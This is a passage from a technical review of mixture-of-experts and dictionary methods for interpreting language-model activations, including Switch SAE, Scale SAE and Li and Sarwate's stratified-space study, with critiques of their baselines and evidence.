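An expert that starts out slightly better than the others receives more activations, improves faster and then receives still more. The others may end up receiving none, which researchers call collapse. Chaudhari and colleagues show a small example with two input features and three experts, trained three times from different starting values. The loss was 0.08 when one expert received every input, 0.04 when a second received a small portion, and 0.025 when all three were in use.

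Collapse was clearly a failure there, but experts can also go unused because the data have fewer pieces than the model has experts. The number of experts in use does not distinguish the two cases. Gaussian mixtures can also get stuck at a poor solution during training. Shafran and colleagues got a worse fit when they started from random centroids than when they started from k-means, and the trained centroids were closer together, on average 72 units apart instead of 108.

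The usual remedy for collapse is an extra loss that rewards equal shares. The version in *Switch Transformers*, which Mudide and colleagues adopt, is

N·Σf_iP_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of activations that go to expert i, and P_i is the average weight that the gate gives expert i. The fractions f_i come from hard choices and have no slope, so training acts on P_i. The pressure on each P_i is proportional to f_i, so the busiest expert loses weight fastest. If the gate is fully confident, P_i equals f_i and the loss becomes N·Σf_i², which is lowest, at 1, when every share is 1/N.

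(Fedus and colleagues state that equal shares minimize the loss in general, but an unsure gate can go lower. If nine activations in ten have weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the tenth has weights of 0 and 1, the shares are 90% and 10% but the loss is 0.93.)

Balancing is meant to improve efficiency. In a Switch Transformer, each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, and any extra tokens skip the layer. Mudide and colleagues also balance their experts to reduce overhead. The loss does not account for the shape of the data.

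The balancing loss is a problem for anyone who wants to recover strata of unequal size. Suppose one stratum holds 90% of the activations and another holds 10%. A confident gate that separates them perfectly has a balancing loss of 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. To lower this to 1, the gate must move 40 activations out of every 100 in the whole dataset from the large stratum to the second expert, and 80% of that expert's activations then come from the wrong stratum. The Switch SAE multiplies the balancing loss by 3d, where d is the length of the activation. With d = 768, the correct division adds 1,475 more to the loss per activation than the equal one, so its total loss is lower only if it reduces the squared error by more than that.

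Extra experts reduce the mixing. With ten experts, nine could cover the large stratum and the tenth could cover the small one, so each expert would receive an equal share of the data, all from one stratum. But this would split the large stratum into nine regions, and any stratum with less than a tenth of the data would still have to share an expert. With 128 experts, that threshold is about 0.8%.

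Mudide and colleagues varied the multiplier from 0.001d to 100d and found that it had little effect on the reconstruction error, which was lowest at 3d for both 16 and 32 experts. Balancing therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little. That could be because the natural regions are similar in size, or because the error hardly depends on where the boundaries between regions are. In the second case, a good reconstruction is no evidence that the boundaries are in the right place.

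A Gaussian mixture has no such pressure because it learns the weights π_k from the data. If A's weight in the two-region example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its responsibility for (2, 0) would drop from 0.83 to 0.35, which is correct when nine in ten activations come from B.

### Choosing the number of regions

All four gates require the number of regions to be set before training starts. Using them to recover strata therefore assumes either that the researcher knows how many strata there are or that the number doesn't matter much. Too few regions merge different strata, and too many split single strata. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right number, because more regions generally allow a closer fit whether or not they correspond to actual strata.

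In practice, researchers choose the number of regions for other reasons. Mudide and colleagues choose it to study the trade-off between computation and accuracy. Li and Sarwate use seven experts, one for each sparsity level they want to try, and separately set the number of strata to five "for easier analysis". Shafran and colleagues try 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. They also give every region ten loadings, as a conservative approximation to its intrinsic dimension, so their model cannot be used to find differences in dimension between regions.

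If the language model is itself a mixture of experts, a researcher can reuse its router as the gate. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, do this for one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. They give each expert a small dictionary for its outputs. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance, compared with 38.7% when they shuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every sequence. Part of this gain follows from the architecture, because each expert's outputs span at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions. The model's designers chose the number of experts, so 128 is no more natural than other choices for the number of regions.

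With a fixed list of regions, every activation is also treated as belonging to one of them. Softmax weights and responsibilities always add up to one, so an activation unlike anything in the training data still gets an assignment, often a confident one. In the two-region example, the point (3, 5) is ten standard deviations from B's centre, but B's responsibility for it is practically 1 because A fits even worse. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their model can force rare activations into regions that fit them badly. Such cases could be detected from the density N(x; μ_k, C_k), which is tiny even for the best region, but dividing by the total removes this information from the responsibilities.

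## A mixture of dictionaries with different sparsity levels

Li and Sarwate built their model, published in February 2025, to test whether a language model's last-layer vectors form a stratified space. They conjectured that the dimension of this space varies with the subject of the text and with how well the language model predicts it. Each expert in their mixture has a dictionary with a different limit on the number of active atoms. Experts with higher limits should suit text whose vectors vary in more directions. The experiments show that texts from different sources separate, but they give much weaker evidence about dimension, although Li and Sarwate concluded that the results confirm a stratified structure.

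### Seven experts and six data sets

The study uses 500 texts from each of six data sets and three language models. RoBERTa, released in 2019, is an encoder that processes a whole text at once and was trained to fill in missing words. Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are small models that predict the next token. Their vectors have 2,048 and 1,536 entries, respectively, compared with 768 for RoBERTa's base version.

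Each vector goes through the mixture as follows:

1. The attention gate described in the previous section gives the seven experts weights that add up to one.
2. Each expert computes a code for the vector, with one weight for each of its 32 atoms, using a learned algorithm called LISTA.
3. The expert keeps only the largest entries of the code. The seven limits are 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.
4. Each expert multiplies its code by its dictionary, and the mixture adds up the seven reconstructions in proportion to the gate's weights.

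After training the model for 100 passes through the data, Li and Sarwate divide the texts into five strata, a number they fixed in advance. For each stratum, they report the PCA dimension, which is the number of principal components needed to explain 75% of the variance, and the average sparsity level of the experts that its texts use.

Each dictionary has only 32 atoms for a vector of at least 768 entries. The seven experts have 224 atoms in total, so all their reconstructions lie in a subspace of at most 224 dimensions. Superposition is the usual reason for sparse coding, but it doesn't justify using a dictionary this small.

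The expert with a sparsity limit of 32 can use all of its atoms at once, so the limit has no effect. Its reconstructions lie in a single subspace of at most 32 dimensions, as they would with PCA.

The study also has little data, about 13 vectors per atom if each text supplies one vector. The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on chat text and the Pile had about 12,000 tokens per atom. Small dictionaries need less data, but with 13 vectors per atom, the details of an individual dictionary could easily depend on which texts were in the sample.

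### How LISTA finds a code

LISTA stands for Learned Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, introduced it as a faster version of an existing method, ISTA. For a fixed dictionary D, ISTA looks for the code γ that minimizes

½‖x − Dγ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in γ)

It starts with every weight at zero and repeats the step

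γ ← h(Wx + Sγ)

where W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L. The constant L has to be larger than the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps from overshooting. The function h moves every entry towards zero by α/L and sets it to zero if it would change sign.

If two atoms point in similar directions, the matrix S lowers the score of one at the next step when the other has a positive weight. Gregor and LeCun call this "explaining away", because one atom already accounts for part of the input that the other would otherwise explain.

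With the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input (2, 0), α = 0.2 and L = 2, the first step gives weights of 0.9 and 0.7, although only the first atom points in the direction of the input. The second step gives 1.07 and 0.69. The second weight keeps shrinking and reaches zero at step 21, and the first settles at 1.8. The squared error is 0.47 after the first step and 0.04 at the end.

Twenty-one steps is a lot for an input with two entries. LISTA keeps the same formula but fixes the number of steps in advance and learns W, S and the thresholds from examples. Gregor and LeCun first computed the best codes with a slow, accurate method, then trained the network to predict them. The learned matrices can work better than ISTA's because they only have to work on inputs like the training data. Running more steps than were used in training is not guaranteed to improve the result.

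*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) says that 10 to 20 learned layers can replace 100 or more iterations of FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA. Gregor and LeCun give a lower figure for FISTA, saying that it may need several dozen iterations. The newer paper also describes a version of LISTA in which every step has its own matrices, whereas the original uses the same S throughout.

An SAE's encoder is closely related to the first step of LISTA, where γ is zero, so Sγ disappears and only a matrix multiplication and a threshold remain. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) interprets the SAE in these terms, with the added condition that no weight is negative. LISTA's later steps let atoms compete, which an SAE's encoder cannot do in a single step, so Li and Sarwate's experts may well choose better codes than an SAE would with the same atoms. Comparing their mixture with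 an ordinary SAE would therefore change both the encoder and the division into regions.

The thresholds inside LISTA can already set weights to zero, so adding a hard limit on the number of atoms creates a second source of sparsity. An expert with a limit of 32 may use only ten atoms, so L0, the number it uses, could be well below the limit.

### Why a limit might reveal dimension

The idea behind the limits works in the simple case where a group of vectors lies in a linear subspace. If the subspace has 20 dimensions, 20 suitable atoms reconstruct the vectors exactly, and fewer leave an error. A gate that always picked the lowest sufficient limit would therefore indicate the dimension to within a few units.

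However, training on reconstruction error alone steers the gate away from limits that are too low, but not from limits that are higher than necessary. An expert that may use 32 atoms can represent a line as well as one that may use 8, since it can leave 31 unused. For the 20-dimensional piece, the limits of 20, 24, 28 and 32 would all work equally well. A low-dimensional group could therefore end up with any expert. The best affine model of Budd and colleagues avoids this problem by adding a penalty for every direction it uses.

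Martinez and colleagues avoid it in another way. Their experts are variational autoencoders, networks that compress each point to a few random coordinates and then rebuild it. Each expert k has a target dimension d, and the loss includes the penalty

(1/d) × [sum of (σ_i − 1)² for the d largest σ] + (1/(D − d)) × [sum of σ_i² for the rest]

Here D is the number of entries in the data vector, and the singular values σ_i measure how strongly the expert's output responds to movement in each direction. An expert that reproduces a d-dimensional surface should have d singular values near 1 and the rest near 0.

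In three dimensions, an expert meant for lines has no penalty if its values are 1, 0 and 0, but a penalty of 0.5 if they are 1, 1 and 0. An expert meant for planes has the opposite penalties. The plane expert is therefore penalized for treating a plane as a line, and also for wasting its capacity on a line, which a simple upper limit on atoms does not discourage. Martinez and colleagues tested this on 3,000 points from a circle crossing a plane, and the gate sent nearly every point to the right expert except near the crossings. They had to supply the number of experts and the target dimensions.

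An expert's limit also doesn't give the dimension of its group of vectors, because the expert can use different atoms for each vector. An expert with a limit of 8 can pick any 8 of its 32 atoms, which allows about 10.5 million combinations. Each vector is described with at most 8 directions, but the group as a whole can spread over all 32 instead of lying in one 8-dimensional subspace.

PCA measures the spread of the whole group, so the two figures can differ even when the method works correctly. Suppose one group lies along three perpendicular lines through the origin, with equal variance on each, and another fills a plane evenly. A vector in the first group needs one atom and a vector in the second needs two, but PCA needs three components to reach 75% of the variance in the first group and only two in the second. The first group therefore has the lower dimension at almost every point but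 the higher PCA dimension.

### The average sparsity levels

The seven limits add up to 140, so a gate that weighted every expert equally would produce an average sparsity level of 20. In RoBERTa, the averages for the five strata are all between 19.5 and 20.7.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. If the weights start equal, moving 3% of the weight from the expert with a limit of 8 to the expert with a limit of 32 raises the average by 0.7 atoms. The highest and lowest averages differ by at most 1.2 atoms, while neighbouring limits differ by 4.

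A gate can produce an average near 20 by spreading its weight evenly across the experts, giving it all to the middle expert, or splitting it equally between the experts with the lowest and highest limits. Gating entropy, which Li and Sarwate also report, measures how evenly a gate spreads its weight. It is 2.8 bits for seven equal weights, 1 bit for two equal weights, and 0 when one expert gets all the weight. Low entropy would show that the gate concentrated its weight on few experts for a text, but not why.

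The averages give little support to the idea that the sparsity limits separate the strata. If the gate spreads each embedding's weight across the experts, all the strata use nearly the same blend. If it assigns each embedding mainly to one expert, the low and high limits must nearly balance within every stratum, or most of the weight must go to experts with middle limits.

Chance could also account for much of the range. Suppose a gate picked one expert at random for each text and the five strata had 600 texts each. The averages would have a standard error of about 0.33, and a range of 1.2 would come up between 5% and 10% of the time. (This is the noisiest case. Soft weights vary less from text to text, so with them a range of 1.2 would be less likely to be an accident.)

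The averages can also understate how many atoms the mixture uses, because the gate is soft and all seven experts can contribute to the same reconstruction. With equal weights, the average limit is 20, but up to 140 of the 224 atoms can be active. The embedding is then reconstructed from a blend of seven experts' outputs rather than from a short code specific to one region.

### Two orderings of the same strata

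If both figures measure dimension, strata with more principal components should also have higher average sparsity levels. The Spearman rank correlation is a convenient check. For five strata it equals

1 − (sum of squared differences in rank)/20

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbouring strata lowers a perfect score to 0.9.

In RoBERTa, the two orders are identical, so the correlation is 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, they only partly agree. In the DeepSeek model, strata with more principal components mostly have lower sparsity levels, so the correlation is negative.

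RoBERTa's perfect score deserves some weight, because only one of the 120 possible orders of five strata would produce it. If the orders are unrelated, the chance that at least one of three models scores perfectly is about 2.5%. Scores much below 1 carry little weight with only five strata, because a random order scores 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time and 0.8 or higher about 7%.

The change of direction between models is harder to explain. RoBERTa differs from the other two in its design and training, so its last layer might be organized differently. But if the limits generally rose with PCA dimension, the DeepSeek model should show at least a weak positive relation. A negative relation does not disprove stratification, as the case of the three lines and the plane shows, but it does mean that at least one of the two figures is not a reliable measure of dimension.

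### What PCA dimensions can show

The PCA dimensions are better evidence that the groups differ than the sparsity levels are. But the groups may differ only in how they spread out, and the order can depend on the 75% cut-off.

Suppose one group has a variance of 8 along its first component and 0.2 along each of ten others, and a second group has variances of 4, 3 and 3, so that both total 10. With a cut-off of 75% of the variance, the first group has dimension 1 and the second has dimension 3. With a cut-off of 90%, the first has dimension 6 and the second still has dimension 3. The two cut-offs rank the groups in opposite orders, though neither cut-off is wrong.

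Dividing a cloud with no strata can also produce groups with different PCA dimensions. For example, a single Gaussian cloud in seven dimensions, with a variance of 6 in one direction and 0.5 in each of the others, has a PCA dimension of 3 at the 75% cut-off. Suppose we cut it across the long direction into three bands, with walls half a standard deviation on either side of the centre. The two outer bands then have a PCA dimension of 5 and the middle band has 6, entirely because of where the cuts fall.

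A control on unstructured data would show how large such differences can be. The experimenter could draw 3,000 vectors from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, train the same mixture on them, and compare the PCA dimensions of the resulting groups. If the dimensions differed much more across the real strata than across these groups, a single Gaussian would not plausibly explain the differences.

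Dimension estimators based on neighbours would not settle the question either, because they remain unreliable even when the data are first sorted into sensible groups. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for several categories of image in ResNet-34, an image-recognition network. The estimates for individual categories rose from layer to layer, as the overall estimates had, although the true dimension cannot rise.

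Martinez and colleagues compared dimension estimators on shapes of known dimension. They placed a helix, a torus (the surface of a ring) and spheres of dimension 4 and 7 in a 50-dimensional space, far enough apart not to touch, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate. The table gives the number of points for which each method found the right dimension. Local PCA is PCA on the neighbours of each point, not on a whole group.

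| Shape | Dimension | Points | Local PCA | Levina–Bickel | Diffusion method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helix | 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,338 |
| Torus | 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 867 |
| 4-sphere | 4 | 2,500 | 2,499 | 933 | 2,449 |
| 7-sphere | 7 | 4,000 | 80 | 1,024 | 3,920 |

The diffusion method was right for 86% of the points, local PCA for 26% and Levina–Bickel for 20%. The diffusion method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Near a surface, the network's corrections point straight back towards it. In a space of D dimensions, the corrections around a point on a d-dimensional surface therefore span D − d directions, and subtracting the number of those directions from D gives d.

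The 86% is somewhat inflated, because Martinez and colleagues report the noise range that gave the best accuracy, and picking it required knowing the answer. The method also got fewer than half the points on the torus right. Without noise, local PCA got 99.4% of points right on a circle that crosses a sphere. The comparison is therefore mostly a warning about noise, and it also applies to PCA dimensions in a language model's last layer, because nobody knows how much of the variation there counts as noise.

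### What separates the texts

The clearest finding is that the gate treats texts from different sources differently. It must therefore be responding to real differences between the vectors, though these need not be differences in dimension.

Four of the six data sets consist of reviews. Judging by the papers that Li and Sarwate cite, the reviews come from IMDb, Amazon, Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and a fifth data set consists of tweets. Texts from these sources differ in length, punctuation and layout as well as subject. An IMDb review can run to several paragraphs, while the Rotten Tomatoes texts are single sentences. A gate could therefore separate the data sets by format alone, even if all the texts belonged to one stratum.

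Using reviews also narrows the range of text. Code, mathematics, legal documents and languages other than English would be a much stronger test of the conjecture that dimension depends on subject.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, so two of the six sources probably contain much the same text. A gate that responds to content should treat these two sources alike. If the gate separates them, it must be responding to differences in how the data sets were prepared. Merging the two and keeping the other four apart would leave five groups, the number of strata that Li and Sarwate chose, even if the groups did not differ in dimension.

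How the seven experts become five strata also matters. If the strata come from grouping texts with similar gate weights, they will differ somewhat in average sparsity simply because that average is calculated from the same weights. If they come from grouping the vectors themselves, a difference in sparsity would be a separate finding.

Li and Sarwate also report distances between experts, but these are expected to be large even if the experts describe the same region. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so dictionaries initialized with different random values are far apart before training. Two dictionaries can also contain the same atoms in a different order, and an entry-by-entry comparison then gives a large distance. Comparing the subspaces the dictionaries span would avoid the ordering problem.

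### The missing comparisons

Expert assignments, gating entropy, distances between experts, and PCA dimensions describe the trained mixture, but determining whether it is better than a simpler model requires comparing their reconstruction errors. The fairest comparison would be with a single dictionary of 224 atoms that uses LISTA and may activate the same number of atoms per vector. If that dictionary reconstructed the vectors equally well, dividing them among experts would not have improved accuracy.

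One could test whether the different sparsity limits matter by training a second mixture in which all seven experts have a limit of 20. If it separated the data sets equally well, the separation would not depend on the different limits. One could also swap the limits between experts and retrain. If the limits reflect dimension, each group of texts should go to the expert that now has the same limit as the group's previous expert.

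The study also doesn't test a null hypothesis, unlike Robinson and colleagues' study of token-table embeddings. A mixture with seven experts always returns seven sets of weights, whether or not the vectors have any strata.

Two later papers cite the study as if it had settled the question, though neither repeats the experiment. Martinez and colleagues, whose own experiments use artificial shapes and molecules, write that Li and Sarwate identified a union of manifolds in the embedding space. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, cite the study along with the work of Shafran and colleagues for the claim that density and intrinsic dimension vary between regions of a language model's representations.

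McKenzie and colleagues do use the idea, but they avoid one of its weaknesses because they don't have to fix the number of regions at five in advance. To choose good practice problems for training a language model, they sort the problems into a tree using the model's own vectors from an intermediate layer, averaged over each prompt. At each branch, they apply PCA and keep enough components for 95% of the variance, so the number of components can differ between branches. They then look for clusters and repeat the process within each one. They stop when they find no further clusters, when the clusters become too small, or when a group looks like one connected patch of low dimension. The number of regions therefore depends on the data and a few thresholds.

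The test for low dimension uses TwoNN, which compares the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours and is one of the two estimators that Schulte and Rügamer found unreliable. This is a serious problem for anyone citing the tree as evidence that regions differ in dimension, but it may matter little for choosing practice problems, where a group is useful if its members are similar enough for progress on one to predict progress on another.

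## Sparse autoencoders divided into experts

The Switch SAE, which Mudide and colleagues first posted in 2024, divides a large dictionary among many small TopK SAEs (experts) and uses only one of them for each activation. They designed it to reduce the compute needed to train very wide dictionaries, and do not claim that the experts correspond to strata. It is still useful evidence about local dictionaries because they trained it alongside ordinary SAEs of the same width and checked whether the experts had learned the same atoms.

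### The operation count

An ordinary TopK SAE has to score every atom for every activation to find the largest scores. Gao and colleagues had already written code that skips inactive atoms in the other compute-heavy steps of training, so scoring was the main computation left. A Switch SAE scores only the atoms of the expert that its gate selects.

Mudide and colleagues compare costs by counting the entries of the matrices that process each activation. For M atoms in d dimensions, divided equally among N experts, the counts are

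TopK SAE: 2Md

Switch SAE: dN + 2Md/N

The first term for the Switch SAE is the gate, and the second is the encoder and decoder of one expert. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per entry for each activation.

In GPT-2 small, d is 768. A TopK SAE with 24,576 atoms has 37.7 million entries and uses about 226 million operations per activation. If the atoms are split among 32 experts, each expert has 768 atoms and 1.18 million entries, and the gate adds 25,000 entries. Running the gate and one expert takes about 7.2 million operations, 31 times fewer.

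Dividing the dictionary among more experts helps less and less, because the gate grows with the number of experts. Mudide and colleagues give a saving of up to 128 times for 128 experts, but this leaves out the gate. With the gate included, the saving is 96 times, because the gate accounts for a quarter of the entries in use. The saving peaks at about 111 times with 222 experts, after which adding experts makes the model slower.

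Fewer operations may not mean less time. Bistras and Johnson gave each expert of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary and scored a sixteenth as many atoms per token as one of their comparison models did, but training took 10–12% more accelerator time. They had not found the cause of the slowdown, and better code might fix it. Mudide and colleagues expect the largest time savings when each expert runs on its own processor.

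### Equal compute and equal width

The main experiments use layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about 820 million tokens of web text. In the compute-matched comparison, every expert is as wide as the TopK SAE, with 24,576 atoms. A Switch SAE with eight experts therefore has 196,608 atoms but uses about the same compute per activation as the TopK SAE. It had a lower reconstruction error and recovered more of the loss than the TopK SAE at every L0 tested, from 8 to 128. In a separate comparison with 32 active atoms, Switch SAEs often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

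This is a good result for training efficiency, but it does not show that using regions improves reconstruction. The gate only made it practical to train the Switch SAE with eight times as many atoms, and wider dictionaries usually reconstruct better.

The width-matched comparison holds the total at 24,576 atoms and divides them among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. The Switch SAEs were consistently slightly worse than the TopK SAE but mostly better than two older kinds of SAE. The gap to TopK narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and Mudide and colleagues suggest it may become imperceptible in very large ones.

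The loss is surprisingly small given how narrow the experts are. With 128 experts, each has only 192 atoms, so its reconstructions can vary along at most 192 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space. The small loss could mean that the activations sent to each expert vary in relatively few directions, or that 192 well-chosen directions would describe most activations in this layer about as well without any division into regions. A single SAE with 192 atoms would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

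Switch SAEs did particularly well at low L0. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the few atoms that matter most for an activation tend to belong to the same expert. As L0 rises, the model also describes finer details, and the atoms for these may belong to experts that the gate has not selected.

They also tested other layers, the separate outputs of attention and MLP layers, and one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives some of these results for SAEs of equal width, with eight experts and 64 active atoms.

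| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

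Mudide and colleagues conclude that dividing the dictionary hardly worsens reconstruction of the residual stream but has a much larger effect on attention and MLP outputs. The contrast looks this large partly because scores on the residual stream are close to the maximum. In Gemma's residual stream, the Switch SAE leaves 4.5% of the variance unexplained instead of 3.9%, an increase of about 15%. The increases are 28% for GPT-2's attention outputs and 22% for its MLP outputs, so the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

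The damage to the language model's predictions differs more. For attention outputs, the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover rises from 6.2% to 15.2%. This may be because an attention layer adds up the outputs of several heads, each of which can draw different information from the text, so a single expert would often lack some of the atoms it needs.

### Copies across experts

Mudide and colleagues suspected that a divided dictionary does worse than an undivided one of the same size because it contains duplicate features, since no grouping can put all the features that occur together in the same expert. They looked for near copies by counting the atoms whose nearest neighbour in the dictionary had a cosine similarity to them above 0.9, meaning an angle of less than about 26 degrees.

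The TopK SAE had essentially no such atoms. In the Switch SAEs, the share was between 5% and 10%, and it was lower at higher L0. The average similarity between nearest neighbours was also higher than in the TopK SAE, so the atoms were somewhat more redundant in general, in addition to the outright copies.

Duplication could be much higher than these figures. In the earlier example of ten topics and ten tones, 100 of the local model's 110 vectors had exact copies in other regions. Perhaps most features of GPT-2 belong to one kind of activation, and the gate has learned to keep them together. Or the copies may be more than 26 degrees apart, perhaps because each expert saw only part of the data and learned the direction imprecisely. Separate atoms would be justified only if a feature such as the past tense actually points in a somewhat different direction in each region, which could also explain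 the gap.

Duplication may not explain the whole loss in accuracy. An easy test would be to compare the Switch SAE with a TopK SAE that has a tenth fewer atoms. If duplication were the only cause, the two should be about equally inaccurate. Accuracy could also fall because the gate sends an activation to the wrong expert, or because an activation needs atoms from two experts, even if the experts have no atoms in common.

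The 16 experts in a Switch SAE tested by Mudide and colleagues specialise, but only moderately. For each pair of experts, the researchers matched every atom in one to the most similar atom in the other and averaged the similarities. If the experts had divided the features cleanly, the average should have been about 0.2, the value for random blocks of a TopK SAE, but it was higher for every pair. One expert had little in common with most of the others, while experts 7 and 10 were very similar.

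In a two-dimensional map of a larger Switch SAE with about 65,000 atoms and eight experts, the encoder rows, which determine when an atom is active, cluster by expert. The decoder vectors, which determine what the atom adds to the reconstruction, are more scattered. An expert's atoms may therefore respond to the same part of activation space without sharing a distinctive set of directions. The encoder map also contains small, isolated groups of points that are copies of one feature from several experts.

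Copies make the atoms harder to use. Switching off a concept, for example, requires finding its atom in every expert, because missing one would leave the concept in place for some activations. Mudide and colleagues raise this concern but do not test it.

In automated interpretability scoring of 1,000 random atoms from each SAE, atoms from compute-matched Switch SAEs did about as well as those from the TopK SAE. At equal width, the language-model judge recognised more of the passages where an atom was active for Switch atoms than for TopK atoms (a higher true-positive rate), but it also wrongly accepted more passages where the atom was inactive (a lower true-negative rate).

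Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplicates of frequent features, which are easy to recognise when present but also easy to detect by mistake when absent. A broad description such as "verbs" would produce the same pattern. The judge may have answered "yes" more often, so the result doesn't show whether the atoms are easier or harder to interpret overall.

### Several experts at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, attribute the Switch SAE's duplication to its use of a single expert per activation. In their alternative, Scale SAE, the gate selects several experts for each activation, and a step called feature scaling pushes the atoms within an expert apart.

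The selected experts share one budget of active atoms. Suppose the budget is four, one expert's highest scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1, and another's are 6, 2, 1 and 0. A single TopK selection across both keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5, so the first expert contributes three atoms and the second one. Giving each expert two atoms would have replaced the 5 with a 2. After the selection, the model multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds the results.

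(The selection uses the scores before the gate's weights apply. An atom with a score of 9 in an expert with weight 0.1 therefore beats one with a score of 7 in an expert with weight 0.6, although the second would probably contribute more.)

Feature scaling works on the encoder. If w_j is the encoder row for atom j and w̄ is the average row in its expert, the model uses

w̄ + (1 + ω)(w_j − w̄)

instead of w_j, where ω is a number learned in training. When ω is positive, the rows move away from their average. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. With ω = 1 they become (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the similarity falls to 0.38. Xu and colleagues call the average the low-frequency part and the deviations the high-frequency part, by analogy with image filters, though no actual frequencies are involved.

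Because the rows w_j are learned, training could reach the same final encoder with ω fixed at zero. Any benefit from feature scaling must therefore come from making good solutions easier to find. Xu and colleagues found that ω always became positive and was larger when more experts were active. With 16 active experts, feature scaling lowered the reconstruction error by 10.9% on average, and at an L0 of 16 it more than halved the share of near copies.

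### A baseline with 768 atoms

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method has 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing SAEs divided into experts. They also report errors on web text 37% to 43% below those of the next-best baseline at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. These figures are difficult to interpret because of the models used for comparison.

The experiments, like those on the Switch SAE, use layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Scale SAE divides its 24,576 atoms among 64, 128 or 256 experts and activates two, four or eight of them, respectively, so the active experts always have 768 atoms in total. To match this amount of computation, Xu and colleagues gave the TopK SAE 768 atoms in total.

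That comparison is fair for a given amount of computation, although it ignores the gate, which adds about 17% to the computation with 256 experts. But a TopK SAE with 768 atoms is a very weak dictionary for activations with 768 entries. Scale SAE has 32 times as many atoms, so its lower error doesn't show that dividing a dictionary improves it. Showing that would require a comparison with a TopK SAE with 24,576 atoms, which Mudide and colleagues included in their study and Xu and colleagues did not.

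Xu and colleagues trained a Switch SAE with 24,576 atoms and 32 experts, and it did not outperform the TopK SAE with 768 atoms. Mudide and colleagues trained the same configuration on the same layer and found it only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 atoms. For both results to hold, a TopK SAE would have to gain almost nothing from 32 times as many atoms. More likely, the Switch SAE trained badly in the later study, since Xu and colleagues describe instability in their own models when only one expert is active. If this Switch SAE baseline was unusually poor and repetitive, the claims of 24% and 99% overstate the improvement.

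On a biomedical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the TopK SAE with 768 atoms recovered slightly more of the loss than Scale SAE at L0 values up to 4, but Scale SAE did better from 8 upwards. Scale SAE also had the highest interpretability scores of the models tested.

### Two experts or one region

Scale SAE's comparison of different numbers of active experts matters more for the idea of separate regions. Xu and colleagues found that training with one active expert was always unstable and gave high error. Using two or more worked much better, with only small differences among two, four and eight. Models with 16 active experts did worse at some sparsity levels, but feature scaling fixed most of the problem.

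If activations came from separate regions, a good gate would need to select only one expert for each. An activation that needs two experts is more like a sum of parts, as in the additive mixtures of Bhalla and colleagues. With eight of 256 experts active, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of experts, so it makes little sense to assign each activation to a region. Such a model has more in common with the block-sparse featurizer, which activates several groups of atoms at once. Xu and colleagues describe Scale SAE as intermediate between a Switch SAE and an undivided SAE.

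The sum for the token "apples" in "I love apples but hate oranges completely" used eight active experts. Expert 0 supplied atoms for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Expert 50 supplied two atoms for the company Apple, and expert 61 supplied one for words ending in "s". These atoms describe grammar, meaning and spelling, and it is hard to imagine one region that would cover exactly this combination. Expert 0 also mixes grammar with botany, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as imperfect specialisation.

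They also recorded which experts handled 1,500 past-tense verbs. When several experts were active at once, a few experts handled most of the verbs, but when only one was active, the verbs were spread evenly across the dictionary. This would be expected if the past tense is one property among many. A gate that can choose several experts can send all the verbs to a past-tense expert and add others for their remaining properties. If it must choose only one, it may sort the verbs by another property, such as meaning, and every expert then has to represent the past tense separately.

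But two experts could also beat one for less interesting reasons. If the number and size of the experts stay the same, a second expert doubles the number of atoms available to each activation. It also helps when the gate's choice is uncertain, because an activation near a boundary gets the dictionaries on both sides. And if training with one expert was unstable, part of the gain comes from removing that instability. The Switch SAE's small losses on the residual stream suggest that a single expert can do quite well when training succeeds.

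Better reconstruction may also make it harder to know what each expert does. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) examines when an accurate mixture also gives accurate estimates of its individual experts. It proves that activating fewer experts makes them easier to tell apart at a given input, but also changes how much can be learned about each expert's behaviour across all inputs. It does not conclude that one active expert is always best. The theorems cover mixtures of predictors, not SAEs, but the same tension probably applies. For example, two dictionaries that always appear together could exchange atoms without affecting the reconstruction.

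### Dictionaries opened by an atom

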